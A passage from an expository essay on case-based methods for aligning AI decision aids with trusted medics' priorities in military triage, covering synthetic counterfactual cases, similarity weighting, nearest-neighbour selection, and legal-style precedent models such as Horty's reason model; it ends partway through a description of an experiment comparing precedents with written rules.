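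In triage, a pair might be two nearly identical decisions in which the medic treated A when he was bleeding heavily, but B when A's bleeding was moderate. The method could take a third case in which she treated A, change his bleeding from heavy to moderate, and label the result "treat B". This works if bleeding also determined her choice in the third case. But if A also had a blocked airway in that case, the medic would probably still have treated him, and the label would be wrong.

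In *Counterfactual-Based Synthetic Case Generation*, Sen, Mainali and colleagues (2024) tested the approach for In the Moment. They implemented an existing method, made a variant of it, and developed a third method from research on *algorithmic recourse*, which studies what a person could change to get a different decision, such as how much debt a rejected borrower would have to pay off. Recourse methods usually hold fixed anything the person can't change, such as their age. A triage program needs its own limits, because without them it may generate impossible cases, such as an unconscious casualty who is answering questions.

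Sen and colleagues applied all three methods to two military triage datasets, which drew on work by Soar Technology and Raytheon BBN. They also tried one of the methods on three public datasets to test whether it generalised. They compared how many counterfactuals the methods produced, how accurate the results were, how much the counterfactuals overlapped, and the role of domain knowledge. They call the results encouraging for the two methods they proposed.

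Accuracy is a limited test here, because researchers can measure it only against the labels they already have. A program could get better at predicting those labels even if the medic would reject many of the invented decisions. Researchers could test the invented decisions directly by showing her a sample of the cases and asking what she would do. This check is especially important for counterfactual cases, because they lie close to the point where a decision flips. The medic's answer to such a case might change from one week to the next, as answers did in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies.

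More recent work uses language models for this task. *Counterfactual Modeling with Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design* (2026) adds counterfactual examples to small health datasets, including physiological and environmental sensor data. Later measurements can test a label about a patient's health, but they can't test a label about which casualty a medic would choose.

The labels in the insurance study are even further from any person's decision. The original dataset rated two attributes, risk tolerance and preference for more alternatives, as high or low. Mainali and colleagues turned the four combinations into the numbers 0.01, 0.34, 0.67 and 1.0, and trained a neural network on them to estimate how much risk tolerance each possible plan choice expressed. Because the numbers combined both attributes, two buyers with the same risk tolerance could get different values if one cared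 more about having alternatives. A program that matches the resulting labels has learned to reproduce the network's estimates of risk tolerance, which may not reflect how people choose insurance.

### Case repositories with public judgements

*Case Repositories*, which proposes a store of precedents to guide language models, also uses invented cases but asks people to judge them. Each case is a question someone might ask an AI system, together with a judgement about which kinds of reply would be appropriate. The paper reports a trial of the proposal's first stages on requests for legal advice.

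The collection began with 33 *seed cases*, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users says the company sells user data and runs adverts, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

The researchers then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers. The experts considered five possible kinds of reply: a warning about content rules, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They explained which kinds they found appropriate and what their judgement depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, what data it collected, what its terms of service said, whether its advertisers also collected data, and whether any users were minors. The owner's question had not mentioned minors, so the workshops could bring out features missing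 from the original cases.

Next, GPT-4 wrote variations along one of these dimensions at a time. A setting called the step size controlled how many variations it wrote and how finely they differed. For example, with a step size of three and advertisers' data collection as the dimension, it wrote one version where the advertisers collected no data, one where they collected it but kept it to themselves, and one where they shared it with the company.

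However, the variations changed the question as well as that one detail. The owner had asked an open question about legal strategy, while all three variations asked specifically about privacy or data protection, advertising rules and user consent. If people judged a detailed answer appropriate for a variation but not for the original, the narrower question might be the reason. Comparisons among the three variations are safer, because their questions are nearly the same.

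Finally, members of the public rate each kind of reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit the cases to remove details that make no sense. This is an advantage over automatic counterfactuals because a person judges every labeled case. But *Case Repositories* describes the rating process without giving any ratings, and its creators were still looking for a way to tell when they had collected enough. Unlike the Delegate's cases, the proposal also doesn't measure each rater's priorities, so a repository needs another way to handle disagreement among raters.

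### What the case base leaves out

Counterfactuals and model-written variations start from existing cases and change features that someone has already listed, so they add detail around familiar situations but are unlikely to reach one that nobody thought of. There are also too many possible situations to cover. If five features describe a casualty and each has four levels, there are 1,024 possible casualties and more than 500,000 possible pairs, and a medic who answered 50 probes would cover almost none of them. A program that always retrieves the nearest cases will still return some for a strange situation, however little they resemble it.

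Hard cases are especially easy to miss because someone has to think of them and write them. The dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* has only three scenarios on protocol focus, so it gives a program very little evidence of when a medic would break a rule. Variations of those three would add more scenarios but no new kind of conflict between rules and circumstances.

Attempts to improve the quality of cases can make this gap worse. Case Repositories treats cases that lack key details as weak precedents. This is reasonable for legal questions, where the system can ask for more information. But a triage medic often has to decide before she knows whether a casualty is bleeding internally. A case base of only fully described situations would give her little help, so designers should keep some incomplete cases and record what the decision-maker did not know.

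Even a large case base can lack the feature that explained a decision. Dropping a single field can make different cases identical, as happened with the insurance data. Of the original 32,000 probes, Mainali and colleagues removed the 8,000 that concerned preference for alternatives. Many of the remaining 24,000 had differed only in that attribute, so once it was dropped and the duplicates were removed, 17,400 were left. In triage, the missing field might be a casualty's request that the medic treat his friend first. If she agreed, the program could not tell her decision from one she made because of the friend's injuries. More analysis of the recorded fields would not help, and neither would more invented cases.

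Expert workshops can reduce the problem by finding important features before anyone collects the cases. They work less well for cues that experts use without noticing. For example, a medic may react to how a casualty sounds or moves and later say she based her choice on his pulse.

The decisions also come from exercises. Molineaux and colleagues used a triage simulation built by CACI, and the people who answer the programme's probes know that nobody will die because of their answer. The finding that responders rarely used formal triage tools in real mass-casualty incidents suggests that practice can differ a great deal from training. The virtual-reality results that McVay presented are somewhat reassuring, but they show consistency only between two kinds of exercise. The British trials also used simulated casualties, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*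 reported that analysis of their results was still under way.

Records of real treatment could fill part of this gap. To make a case, a record would have to include who received care and when, the options the medic turned down, and what she knew at the time.

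## How the system retrieves cases and chooses an action

The Trustworthy Algorithmic Delegate uses its cases to estimate which priorities each available action would express, then picks the action whose estimate is closest to the target. A simpler case-based program would find the past situation most like the new one and copy what the medic did.

Mainali and colleagues restate the algorithm of Molineaux and colleagues in pseudocode. Faced with a new probe, the program:

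1. lists the possible actions;
2. analyses each one, with the same simulations, diagnoses and quick rules that it applied to the stored cases;
3. treats each action as a provisional case and retrieves the stored cases most like it, known as its *nearest neighbours*;
4. takes a weighted average of the attribute values in those neighbours;
5. selects the action whose average is closest to the target.

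The program retrieves cases separately for each action. For the choice between casualties A and B, it creates one provisional case in which the medic treats A and another in which she treats B. The labels A and B are specific to each case, so the program has to compare cases using features that mean the same thing in all of them, such as whether the medic treats the person with the better prospects. An old decision to treat a soldier with severe burns might be a neighbour of "treat B" even if that soldier was labelled casualty A.

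The pseudocode also attaches the target to each provisional case, but the retrieval step needs to ignore that field. Otherwise, with a target of 0.8, it would retrieve stored cases with values near 0.8 for every action, and all the actions would seem to fit the target.

### Measuring similarity

*Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) lists the three parts of a standard similarity measure. A *local similarity function* compares two cases on one feature. A set of weights records how relevant each feature is. An *amalgamation function* combines the results into one number. Mainali and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't specify a formula, but a common choice is a weighted average:

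sim(q, c) = Σ ωⱼ sⱼ(q, c) / Σ ωⱼ

Here q is the provisional case, c is a stored case, sⱼ is their similarity on feature *j* (from 0 to 1), and ωⱼ is the similarity weight for that feature.

*Contribution of Case Based Reasoning in the Exploitation of Return of Experience* (2012) describes a tool for comparing railway accidents that works this way and lets users set the weights. If three features have equal weight, and a past accident matches the new one perfectly on two and not at all on the third, the similarity is about 67%. Doubling the third feature's weight would reduce it to 50%, which might drop that accident from the five closest matches the tool displays.

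The local functions involve judgement too. The difference between waiting 10 and 20 minutes for evacuation can decide whether a bleeding soldier lives, while the difference between 170 and 180 minutes probably matters much less. A function that subtracts one time from the other would treat the two differences as equal.

Designers also have to decide how many neighbours to retrieve. With only one, a single odd decision determines the estimate. But a program that gave equal weight to every stored case would produce the same estimate for every action, and the target would no longer affect the choice.

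### From neighbours to a choice

For an action *d*, the program calculates:

estimate(d) = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here vᵢ is the attribute value stored in neighbour *i*, and wᵢ is that neighbour's weight, which normally rises with its similarity. If *t* is the target, the program chooses the action *d* that minimises |estimate(d) − t|.

In this invented example, each action has three neighbours:

| Action | Quality-of-life values of the neighbours | Neighbour weights | Estimate |
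|---|---|---|---|
| Treat A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.78 |
| Treat B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.28 |

The estimate for treating A is (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.78. If the target is 0.8, the estimate for A is 0.02 away and the estimate for B is 0.52 away, so the program treats A. If the target is 0.5, the distances are 0.28 for A and 0.22 for B, so it treats B.

B is a poor match for the 0.5 target, but the program returns the action with the smallest gap, however large that gap is. A designer could set a maximum gap, above which the program refers the choice to a person.

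Averaging can also produce false matches. If an action had two equally weighted neighbours with values of 0.1 and 0.9, its estimate would be 0.5. The action would appear to match a user's target of 0.5 exactly, although neither stored decision reflected a moderate priority.

A related problem affects people like the medic described earlier, whose choices fell at both ends of the scale but averaged 0.52. Because the algorithm compares every decision with that average, it will keep picking actions near the middle of the scale for her whenever they are available.

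The final step doesn't require stored cases. In a triage method from Kitware (2025), a language model estimates the attribute value of each choice, and the method then selects the choice whose value is numerically closest to the target. The Delegate gets its estimates from a different source.

### How similarity weights carry value judgements

Suppose the neighbour weights for treating A came from comparing injuries alone. If the program compared ages alone, the same three stored cases might count very differently:

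| Neighbour of "treat A" | Quality-of-life value | Weight if only injury counts | Weight if only age counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Case 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Case 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 6 |

With weights of 1, 3 and 6, the estimate for treating A falls from 0.78 to 0.66. Suppose also that B's neighbours are equally similar on both features, so B's estimate stays at 0.28. For the user with a target of 0.5, A's estimate is now 0.16 from the target and B's is 0.22 from it. The program therefore treats A instead of B, even though the casualties, the stored decisions and the user's priorities have not changed.

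The change can happen even when injuries still carry some weight. If injury has a share *p* of the total weight and age has the rest, the estimate for A is 0.66 + 0.12*p*. The two actions tie when *p* is 0.5, so the program treats A whenever age has more than half the weight.

Whoever sets these weights decides whether a past decision about a 20-year-old should guide a new one about a 50-year-old. Part of that decision is medical, because age affects the chance of surviving a serious injury. But a person might also give age a high weight because they think the young have a stronger claim to treatment, and no one could tell the reason from the number alone. If each case already includes a good survival estimate that accounts for age, there is less medical reason to weight age separately.

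A user can therefore approve a target of 0.5 without approving everything that determines the choice. Anyone checking such a system would need to see the similarity weights and try different ones, especially where a small change reverses the choice.

### Learning the weights

The Delegate learns its similarity weights from the case base during training. One common way to do this is to hide the attribute value of a stored case, estimate it from the other cases, and record the error. The program repeats this for every case and looks for the weights that minimise the total:

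total error = Σ (vᵢ − v̂ᵢ)²

Here v̂ᵢ is the estimate for case *i* based on all the other cases. If bleeding helps to predict the hidden values and hair colour doesn't, bleeding should end up with a high weight and hair colour with a weight near zero.

*K-Nearest Neighbor Algorithm Coupled with Logistic Regression in Medical Case-Based Reasoning Systems* (2013) tests another method by using it to predict which patients in Brittany would get onto the waiting list for a kidney transplant. Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted combination of features. The researchers used it to set weights for the features and the stored cases, so that some past patients counted for more than others. They compared five systems: nearest neighbours alone, logistic regression alone, and three combinations. Only the combination that weighted both features and cases performed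 well when the data included irrelevant features.

Weights learned from data are not neutral, though learning them may remove a designer's arbitrary guesses. If medics in the case base often put their own unit first, unit membership will help to predict their decisions and may receive a high weight. That is appropriate for estimating affiliation focus, which concerns this preference. It would be more worrying in an estimate of quality of life, because it might mean that the two priorities are mixed up in the cases. Learning separate weights for each attribute would make such problems easier to spot.

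Another difficulty is that datasets are small, because data for this kind of research is difficult and expensive to create (Sen, Weber and colleagues, 2025, *Decision-Maker Alignment*). If a designer tests 20 irrelevant features and each has a 5% chance of appearing useful by accident, on average one of them will. With a few dozen cases, it may be hard to tell that feature from one that really influenced the medics.

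A single set of weights may also be too rigid. Moghaddass and Rudin (2018), in *Bayesian Patchworks*, point out that doctors should compare patients with hip injuries on their hips and related characteristics, and heart patients on their heart health. Their model therefore treats a new patient as a patchwork of earlier ones. Someone with a heart condition and a sports injury can have one neighbour who shares only the heart condition and another who shares only the injury. The model determines which features matter for each neighbour.

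Triage might benefit from something similar, since the time until evacuation matters far more for a chest wound than for a broken finger. However, more flexible weights need more data to estimate and give a person checking the system more to examine.

### Matching several attributes at once

Mainali and colleagues match one attribute, risk tolerance. The natural extension to several is to store a list of values in each case and average each attribute separately. The program can then treat the estimates and the target as points in space and choose the action with the smallest distance between them:

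distance(d) = √ Σ aₖ (estimateₖ(d) − tₖ)²

Here *k* runs over the attributes, and aₖ is the importance of attribute *k*. Setting every aₖ to 1 gives ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose the program also considers mission, and a user's target is 0.8 for quality of life and 0.3 for mission. Treating A is estimated at 0.78 for quality of life and 0.9 for mission, perhaps because A can soon return to duty. Treating B is estimated at 0.28 and 0.4. If the two count equally, A's distance from the target is about 0.60 and B's is about 0.53, so the program treats B, even though A almost exactly matches the target for quality of life. If quality of life counts double, A's distance stays at about 0.60 but B's rises to 0.74, and the program treats A.

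The importance numbers therefore also reflect values, separately from the target and the similarity weights. They don't come automatically from a person's profile. For example, a medic may score 0.3 on mission and not much mind departing from that score, but score 0.8 on quality of life and care a great deal about staying near it.

When attributes overlap, the program may count much of the same information twice, as it might with denial of care and quality of life in a case like the burned rifleman's. If an attribute is irrelevant to a particular choice, its estimate adds only noise to the distance. Kitware addresses this in its own system by predicting how relevant each attribute is when several apply.

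### The original triage experiment

Molineaux and colleagues tested the algorithm on combat triage in CACI's simulation, using labeled decisions from earlier cases. Mainali and colleagues describe the result as improved alignment but don't say how large the improvement was. The result supports the idea that past decisions contain usable information about priorities. However, the test measured agreement with a target, so it doesn't show whether more casualties would survive or whether the medics would endorse the program's choices.

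Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology supplied the labels, so the Delegate's designers couldn't adjust them to suit their algorithm. But if the same functions labeled the stored cases and scored the test, the program could raise its score by copying the functions' errors. Comparing the program's choices with new decisions from the same medics would be a better check.

The algorithm has at least worked outside triage, in Mainali and colleagues' insurance test.

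### Cases and statistics

Supporters of case-based systems sometimes say that these systems reason from examples rather than from statistical regularities. Rauch and colleagues draw a similar contrast, saying that neural networks decide in a fundamentally different way and need an explanation added afterwards.

The contrast with statistics is mistaken, because a weighted average of neighbours is a statistical estimate. Statisticians call one version of it *kernel regression*, a close relative of the kernel density estimation that Cohn and colleagues use for profiles. The similarity weights are statistical too. The program learns how much age or bleeding should count from patterns across the whole case base, since it couldn't work this out from a single decision.

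Moghaddass and Rudin's model makes the connection explicit by writing case-based reasoning as a set of probability distributions. Each neighbour casts one vote for its own outcome, and the score for an outcome *m* is:

h(m) = μ₀ + μ × (number of neighbours with outcome *m*)

Every outcome starts with the constant score μ₀, and each vote adds μ. If μ₀ is 1 and μ is 2, an outcome with three votes scores 7 and an outcome with one vote scores 3. The model then gives the first outcome an average probability of 70%. Moghaddass and Rudin applied the model to public data on heart disease and breast cancer. The model is fully statistical and bases its predictions on particular past patients.

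The Delegate differs from a language model in whose decisions it uses. It can draw on a small number of decisions by people its users already trust, while a language model learns from an enormous amount of text by people nobody chose for their judgement in triage. This advantage weakens as designers add invented cases, because no trusted person made the decisions in them.

A reviewer can also identify the stored cases behind a particular choice and measure their effect. In the worked example, removing Case 1 reduces the estimate for treating A from 0.78 to (3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.66, provided no other case takes its place. For the user with a target of 0.5, the program then switches from B to A. The reviewer can see that the choice of B depended on one past decision and ask whether that decision should have so much influence.

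Training a neural network spreads the influence of each example across many internal numbers, so engineers would usually have to retrain the network to find out exactly what removing one example does. The Delegate partly shares this problem, because removing a case could also change its learned similarity weights. But relearning those weights from a few hundred cases is much easier than retraining a large model.

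### What a retrieved case explains

Suppose the Delegate recommends treating A and displays Case 1, in which a trusted medic treated a soldier with a similar wound. The case contributed to the recommendation, whereas many explanations that developers add to a neural network afterwards may cite factors that played no part in its output. A user can also understand the case without knowing any mathematics.

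But Case 1 alone leaves out most of the calculation. The user would also need to know why the program considered it similar, why it has a quality-of-life value of 0.9, and which cases counted towards treating B. The comparison with B is especially important because the program can choose an action just because the alternative is further from the target. For the user with a target of 0.5, the program initially chose B based on cases with values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Those cases would seem a poor match for a moderate priority unless the user also saw that A was even further from the target.

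Rauch and Weber's *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* describes a system that makes similarity clearer by dividing professional ethics cases into nine components, including principles, roles and actions. Users can then see, for example, that a past case involves the same principle but a different action. In a test on 119 cases, methods that used this structure were 3 to 8 times as likely as random selection to find the precedents that the cases cited. They could still miss many precedents. If random selection found 2% of them, a method that did eight times as well would find 16%.

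In triage, a similar display might show that Case 1 matches the new situation on injury and evacuation time but involves a much younger casualty. A medic who thinks age is important could then discount that case, which she couldn't do if she saw only a similarity score of 0.8.

Even a full display can't guarantee that the stored values are right. In Mainali and colleagues' insurance version, a neural network estimated how much risk tolerance each choice expressed. A user who traced a recommendation back to its cases would find numbers from the kind of model that Rauch and colleagues say needs a separate explanation. In triage, the user would find the output of another team's scoring function. Attaching the medic's own reasons to each case would help, if designers had collected them.

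The calculation also differs from how people normally make such decisions, although R&D World describes the Delegate as emulating a human decision-making process. Some of the Delegate's analyses do imitate the way people imagine consequences or use quick rules, but a medic doesn't ordinarily estimate how strongly each option would reflect her priorities and subtract a target from that estimate. She may treat A because she wants him to walk again, while the program treats him because 0.78 is close to 0.8, which is not the kind of reason she would give to a colleague or a patient's family.

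Examples may persuade people more than they should. Moghaddass and Rudin cite research in which users often had more confidence in a solution when they saw an example case than when they saw only the logic of the decision rule. An example can help users recognise a good recommendation, but a familiar-looking case could also make a bad one more convincing. Researchers could test this by giving users some recommendations with misleading neighbouring cases and counting how often they notice. A good explanation should make users more willing to reject those recommendations and to accept sound ones.

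## How precedents, rules and exceptions constrain a decision

The Trustworthy Algorithmic Delegate treats each stored decision as a measurement of the priorities behind it. It averages the priorities from several decisions, so a single one rarely determines what the system does. In common-law countries, by contrast, once a judge has ruled that one consideration outweighs another, later judges usually have to respect that ruling, called a *precedent*, even if they would have ruled differently. A program could likewise treat a medic's decisions as limits on what it may do.

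### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on principles

People reasoned from cases long before computers. *Casuistry* is the practice of settling a hard moral question by comparing it with clear cases and asking whether the differences matter. The word later became an insult, but Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*. In the 1970s, both had worked with a US commission that wrote ethical recommendations for research on human subjects. They recalled that commissioners with very different religious and philosophical views usually agreed about particular kinds of experiment but disagreed when they explained why.

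The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* explains, people agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, and leave the deeper reasons open. Two medics can agree to treat a man with a blocked airway before a man with a broken wrist, because the first will otherwise die within minutes. They can agree on this even if they disagree about whether the goal is to save as many lives as possible or to help the worst-off person first.

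Sunstein himself raises the objection that any two cases are alike and different in infinitely many ways, so an analogy can't show by itself which similarities matter. He replies that general principles do worse. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court case that allowed forced sterilisation, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used an analogy, but Sunstein thinks he really argued from the public welfare. Sunstein thinks this principle is so general that it could justify almost anything, and that Holmes never tested it against narrower principles drawn from similar cases. In later work, Sunstein conceded that people need some theory to choose among analogies.

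This concession matters because casuists start from cases that everyone accepts and move on to cases that are less like them. The greater the differences, the more the answer depends on someone's view of which ones count.

### Early programs that reasoned from ethical cases

In the 1990s, Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren built Truth-Teller, a program that compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. For each case, the researchers coded the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for and against telling the truth. The program then produced a short written comparison that listed the reasons the two cases shared, the reasons found in only one, and any shared reason that was stronger in one of them.

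Five professional ethicists graded 20 of these comparisons as if they were undergraduates' short answers. Average marks ranged from about 5 out of 10 for sophistication to a little over 6 for reasonableness. Two comparisons written by graduate students averaged about 8. The program seems able to produce a sensible comparison, though people had already done much of the work by identifying the reasons.

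McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, dealt with engineering ethics. A board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States publishes opinions on ethical dilemmas, citing the society's code of ethics and the board's earlier opinions. In one case, an engineer inspecting an apartment building under a confidentiality agreement learned of electrical and mechanical defects that could injure the tenants. The board had to weigh the duty to keep a client's secrets against the duty to protect the public.

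SIROCCO took a dilemma like this one, written as a series of events in a restricted vocabulary, and listed provisions in the code and past cases that might bear on it. A provision about protecting the public is too abstract to match against events, so the program relied on records of how the board had applied each provision before. McLaren compared its lists with the board's own citations, and SIROCCO matched them better than several other retrieval methods, including an ordinary text search. This is good evidence that structured descriptions help a program find relevant precedents, but weaker evidence about the quality of the advice, since a person could read the right precedents and still decide badly.

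McLaren discusses both programs in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011). He meant them to help people reason through a dilemma, and neither program chose an action.

GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, derives a principle from cases. An earlier program of theirs covered only one kind of dilemma, with fewer than 20 possible cases, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. GenEth can handle other kinds. An ethicist describes example cases by stating how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, and which action is right. The program then searches for a principle that gives the right answer in every example. This principle is a set of conditions under which one action is preferable to another.

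Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, called the field inherently interdisciplinary, wanted ethicists closely involved, and told AI researchers to respect their expertise. To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's. One of the five worked on the project, and the Andersons deliberately built their principles from cases on which ethicists agree. The method therefore leaves out the disputed dilemmas that the Delegate is meant for.

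### The reason model

The philosopher John Horty's *reason model* specifies how a precedent can limit later decisions. In the model, a case consists of the facts, the outcome and the reason that decided it. Each fact counts as a reason for one side or the other.

Suppose a medic had to choose between casualties A and B. A was bleeding heavily, which is reason *a* for treating A. B had been waiting longer, which is reason *b* for treating B. She treated A because of the bleeding, so her decision ranks *a* above *b*.

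In a new case, one casualty is again bleeding heavily, the other has been waiting longer, and nothing else favours either of them. The medic must treat the one who is bleeding, because treating the other would mean ranking *b* above *a*, which contradicts the precedent.

Suppose the casualty who has waited longer is also struggling to breathe, which is a further reason *c* for treating him first. The earlier medic never had to weigh the bleeding against *b* and *c* together. The new medic can therefore treat him first without contradicting the precedent, as long as his breathing is at least part of her justification. She can't justify the choice by waiting time alone, because the earlier medic ranked that below heavy bleeding. The precedent also allows her to treat the bleeding casualty first.

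Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, gives the exact definition. Let X be all the reasons present in a past case, and let R be the reasons that decided it. Let U be any set of reasons for the losing side, and V any set of reasons for the winning side. The case ranks V above U when:

U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". V outranks U if every reason in U was present and lost, and V contains all the reasons that won. In the example, X is {*a*, *b*} and R is {*a*}, so {*a*} outranks {*b*}. The case doesn't rank {*a*} above {*b*, *c*}, because *c* was not in X. When the existing cases are consistent with one another, a new decision is allowed if the ranking it creates doesn't contradict any of theirs.

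Each new decision also reduces the freedom of the next person. If the medic treats the bleeding casualty despite *b* and *c*, her decision ranks *a* above the two together, and anyone who later faces the same three reasons must do as she did. Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons in the same way, each adding a little when a dispute requires it.

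The reason recorded for a decision can determine whether it binds a later one. Suppose that in the original case A could also have returned to duty soon, but the medic said she chose A only because of the bleeding. In the new case, the bleeding casualty can't return to duty. The reason model still requires the medic to treat him, because the bleeding alone had outweighed the waiting time. The *result model*, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) also describes, uses only the facts and the outcome. It binds a later decision only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one. This case is weaker, so the medic would be free to choose either casualty.

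On a stricter view, a precedent applies whenever its reason is present. Heavy bleeding would then always come first, even if the other casualty couldn't breathe. This view is simpler to follow, but it turns one decision into a rule for situations the original medic may never have imagined.

Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, proposes Horty's model as a way for AI systems to acquire norms. People can write norms by hand in a logical language, or a program can learn them from data, but neither approach is both scalable and transparent. Precedents might be both, since a collection can grow case by case while people can still inspect every ranking in it.

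The reason model is attractive for a system like the Delegate because anyone can work out which actions the stored cases permit, without similarity weights or a target. A precedent on waiting time also can't lose its force because a programmer has retrieved two more neighbours. But when people are inconsistent, as they were in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, the model makes an uncharacteristic decision binding, whereas an average would dilute it.

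The model also assumes that everyone knows which side each fact favours. In triage, medics sometimes disagree about this. One may see the prospect of lasting impairment as a reason to treat the other casualty first, because treatment will achieve less, while another may see it as a reason to help the person who is worse off. A designer who marks impairment as a point against treatment has settled the question before any precedent applies. Facts that come in degrees, like the rate of bleeding or the number of minutes until evacuation, need a richer version of the model than one built on simple lists of reasons.

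### When precedents conflict

A real collection of decisions will probably contain contradictions. Horty's original test fails on such a collection, which is inconsistent before any new decision is added. Following a suggestion of Horty's, Canavotto requires only that a new decision add no *new* contradiction.

In her example, people who move abroad ask to change the country where they pay income tax. Suppose Omar had a permanent job abroad but had spent only one month there, and the court ruled for his home country because his stay was short. Ruth also had a permanent job abroad and had spent only one month there, but she had a new bank account as well. The court ruled for her because of the job. The two rulings conflict about whether a permanent job outweighs a short stay.

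Carl applies next. Like the others, he has a permanent job abroad and has spent only one month there, but he still owns a house in his home country. The court must rule against him, because only a ruling in his favor would add a contradiction to the record. Omar lost, and Carl offers nothing that Omar didn't, while the case for Carl's home country is stronger than it was for Omar's. Ruth's victory can't help Carl, because she had no house at home and so had a stronger claim than he does.

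Canavotto proves that this method never imposes two incompatible duties, so at least one decision is always permitted, even when precedents contradict each other. She also shows that a program can do the check quickly. Ten possible reasons on each side produce more than a million pairs of opposing sets, but her shortcut compares only the sets that matter. With 30 precedents against the proposed decision and 20 for it, the program needs at most 70 comparisons.

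Sometimes the precedents permit both outcomes, but each outcome contradicts at least one of them. Canavotto suggests counting the defeaters and supporters of each possible decision. A past case is a *defeater* if its ruling conflicts with the proposed decision, and a *supporter* if it went the same way and the new decision is at least as strong. In one of her examples, every possible justification for the plaintiff has one defeater and at least one supporter, while the only justification for the defendant has two defeaters and one supporter. She concludes that ruling for the plaintiff is reasonable. She leaves open what to do when some justifications for each side do better than some for the other.

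Lawyers often resolve a conflict between precedents by asking who made each decision and when. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the court and the date to Horty's result model. For example, a court can't be expected to follow a ruling from the same week, because the other judges may not have published their reasons yet. A military hospital could give priority to its chief surgeon's decisions or to the most recent ones. It would need to justify that choice, though, since a later decision may reflect tiredness as easily as better judgement.

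These methods all treat the stored cases as the work of one institution that ought to be consistent. The Delegate's designers don't make that assumption, because two contradictory decisions may reflect different profiles. The reason model would suit them better if each trusted person had a separate collection of cases, or if a hospital had already decided to take a single position.

### Exceptions and professional guidelines

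Many decisions start from a default and depart from it when something is unusual. In *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues represent exceptions as more specific cases that defeat a general one. In their example, a simple program classifies people as being in good or poor health, and assumes poor health by default. One past patient who exercised regularly and ate well was in good health, and so was another who slept well. A third had an infection and was in poor health.

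A new patient exercises, eats well and has an infection. The program treats the case about exercise and diet as an exception to the default, so it classifies her as healthy. It ignores the infection because the infected patient's case includes neither exercise nor diet and so can't count as an exception to that exception. A clinician would probably object, so Gould and colleagues let users choose which features take priority. If infection ranks above exercise and diet, the program classifies her as being in poor health.

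A crude ranking of features can cause other errors. When Gould and colleagues compared the important features first and the minor ones second, a patient who slept well and exercised was classed as unhealthy, although each feature appeared only in healthy patients' cases. They redesigned the comparison to prevent this, and their version outperformed other interpretable models on data from a clinical trial of patients with brain tumours. Researchers can check the outcomes in those data, but in triage the ranking of features would itself reflect someone's values, just as the similarity weights do.

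In *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment*, Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of a default with exceptions to whole professions. They start from the premise that an AI system doing a professional's job should be at least as competent as the people who normally do it. Professional guidelines are the default, but they may not cover every situation, and sometimes nobody can follow them. Experts then make choices that differ from the textbook but fit the circumstances and earlier cases.

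Their framework checks whether a decision proposed by an algorithm follows the formal rules, and allows a departure when similar past decisions justify it. The demonstration uses the guidelines for Tactical Combat Casualty Care, the US military's standard for treating the wounded on the battlefield.

Suppose the guidelines call for a tourniquet, but the medic has only one left and two casualties who each need one. If an algorithm proposes direct pressure for one of them, a check against the rules alone would reject the proposal. A check that also searched past decisions might find that a trusted medic had done the same when her supplies ran short. It should not accept that precedent when tourniquets are plentiful, because the reason for the departure is missing. Under Horty's model, the exact requirement would be that the reason that justified the past departure is present and that there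 is no additional reason to follow the rule.

Such a check is useful only if it is independent. If the Delegate and the check rely on the same stored cases, an error in those cases will pass through both. Designers could avoid this by keeping a separate collection of departures that other experts have reviewed.

Rules also change. The 2025 guidelines include the new triage model described in *Triage in Action*, in which responders assess casualties in two passes and re-evaluate them as conditions change. The basic plan for field care previously gave no guidance on sorting casualties by their injuries. An old decision that broke no rule at the time might therefore break one now, so each stored decision needs a record of the guidelines in force when it was made.

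Even an up-to-date check can only rule out incompetent decisions, which leaves the hardest choices open. If both casualties fall into the most urgent category, treating either one first may comply with the guidelines, so the program still needs a person's priorities to choose between them.

### Testing precedents against written rules

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) ran an early experiment on whether precedents guide decisions better than written rules. One task was deciding whether moderators should keep or remove a comment on Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion communities. The other was rating a social media post's toxicity from 1 to 5.

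The researchers recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities and 60 from Prolific, a site for paid survey work. The Prolific participants formed two groups, those who had been targets of toxic posts and those who had only seen them. In each group, some participants worked from written guidelines and others from past decisions.

For participants using past decisions, the method had three steps:

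1. A program retrieved the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one.
2. The participant marked each case as a precedent or as not applicable.
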